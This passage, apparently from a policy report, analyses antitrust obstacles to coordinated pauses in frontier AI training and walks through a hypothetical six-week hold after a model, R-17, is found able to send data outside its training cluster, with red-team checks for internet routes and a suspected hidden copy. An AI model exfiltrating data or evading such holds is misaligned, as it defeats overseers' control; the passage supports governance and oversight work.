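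An industry-wide hold would stop work from moving to a rival, but developers who arrange one themselves take a legal risk. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without asking whether it had good effects. Courts could see a joint promise to stop developing new models for six weeks as such an agreement.

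Felstead applies the law to a scheme by the AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, but the companies have little reason to trust each other to stop. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor are easier to defend than a formal agreement among the companies, which is the riskiest version. A formal agreement would need notices, inspections and penalties to work well, and all of these would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an agreement.

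Good intentions may not protect the companies in court. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe. But a company that lost could owe three times the damage it had caused, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials approved.

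A government request changes the developers' position under antitrust law only slightly. If officials ask each developer separately and each agrees without consulting the others, there may be no agreement between competitors, but there may well be one if the companies then telephone one another to settle the dates. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a scheme to raise petrol prices by showing that federal officials had known about it and tacitly approved.

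Officials can give companies more protection from antitrust claims through formal procedures. The Justice Department can tell companies in writing that it does not intend to challenge a plan, though states and private plaintiffs can still sue. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. The government used the Act's procedure to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. But a court might object to using the Act to slow production, because the law is meant to support it.

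A binding law would largely remove the problem, because a company that obeys a legal order is not conspiring with its competitors. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near future. Until Congress acts, the safest way to arrange a common hold would be for officials to write the terms, deliver them to each company separately and have an independent examiner collect the evidence. The companies would learn only whether everyone had stopped.

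### A six-week hold from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, an agency and a developer agree in advance on how to handle an emergency hold. They choose an examiner and a three-person review panel, and a court approves the agreement. In the third week of R-17's reinforcement learning, the examiner finds that the model can send data outside the training cluster.

| Day | What happens | What happens if it goes wrong |
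|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agency sends a written notice. Engineers save a checkpoint and stop the run, and the examiner records the checkpoint's hash | If the job is still running after six hours, the agency may begin the agreed penalty |
| 2 | The developer provides its job records and a list of every cluster it owns or rents | It has 48 hours to explain any gap |
| 7 | The panel decides whether the evidence justifies the hold | If not, the run resumes, and the agency may not impose another hold on the same evidence |
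| 8–28 | Engineers repair the fault while the examiner checks chip use every week | Unexplained training goes to the panel |
| 29–31 | Two independent teams spend 72 hours looking for a route to the internet | Engineers have a week to repair anything they find |
| 39–41 | The teams test the repairs and look for new faults | The agency may ask the panel for a two-week extension |
| 42 | Training resumes from the recorded checkpoint | If the hashes differ, the developer must explain why before it continues |

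Using two teams reduces the risk of a false pass. If each has a 70 per cent chance of finding an existing route, and their errors are independent, at least one will find it 91 per cent of the time. Both could still miss it, so the examiner keeps watching network traffic after the run resumes. If the first test finds nothing and the examiner accepts the result, the developer can restart on day 32 and save more than $350 million at the earlier rate of $250 million a week.

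If the second test fails, the agreement lets the panel extend the hold twice, for two weeks each time. With both extensions, the hold lasts ten weeks and costs $2.5 billion. With p at 0.4 and q at 0.1, the developer would still rather comply, since it would accept a cost of up to $3 billion. But if the hold were open-ended and the developer saw a 30 per cent chance that six weeks would turn into 26, the expected cost would reach $3 billion and it would no longer gain by complying.

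After ten weeks the agency would have to ask the court for more time. Without an extension, the developer could resume R-17, but only on tasks that need no outside connection and with the machines physically disconnected from other networks. This compromise leaves some risk that the model will attack the company's own systems, but it prevents a repeated failure from turning a temporary hold into an unannounced cancellation.

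The two sides may also disagree about whether the developer has obeyed. Suppose the weekly check finds 400,000 unexplained chip-hours. The developer blames a faulty log, while the agency suspects a hidden copy of R-17. The panel has 72 hours to examine the chips' own readings, the power data and the files on the machines, and to interview the engineers. Until it decides, R-17 stays off, so the developer gains no training time by arguing, and the agency cannot impose the penalty on the basis of an accusation alone.

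If the panel finds a hidden run, the agency can impose the penalty set out in the notice and restart the six weeks. If it finds a faulty log, the developer repairs the log and the original timetable continues. When the hold ends, the agency withdraws the threat and confirms in writing that the developer has complied. The examiner then returns the company's records, keeping only the hashes and the findings in case a later official reopens the dispute.
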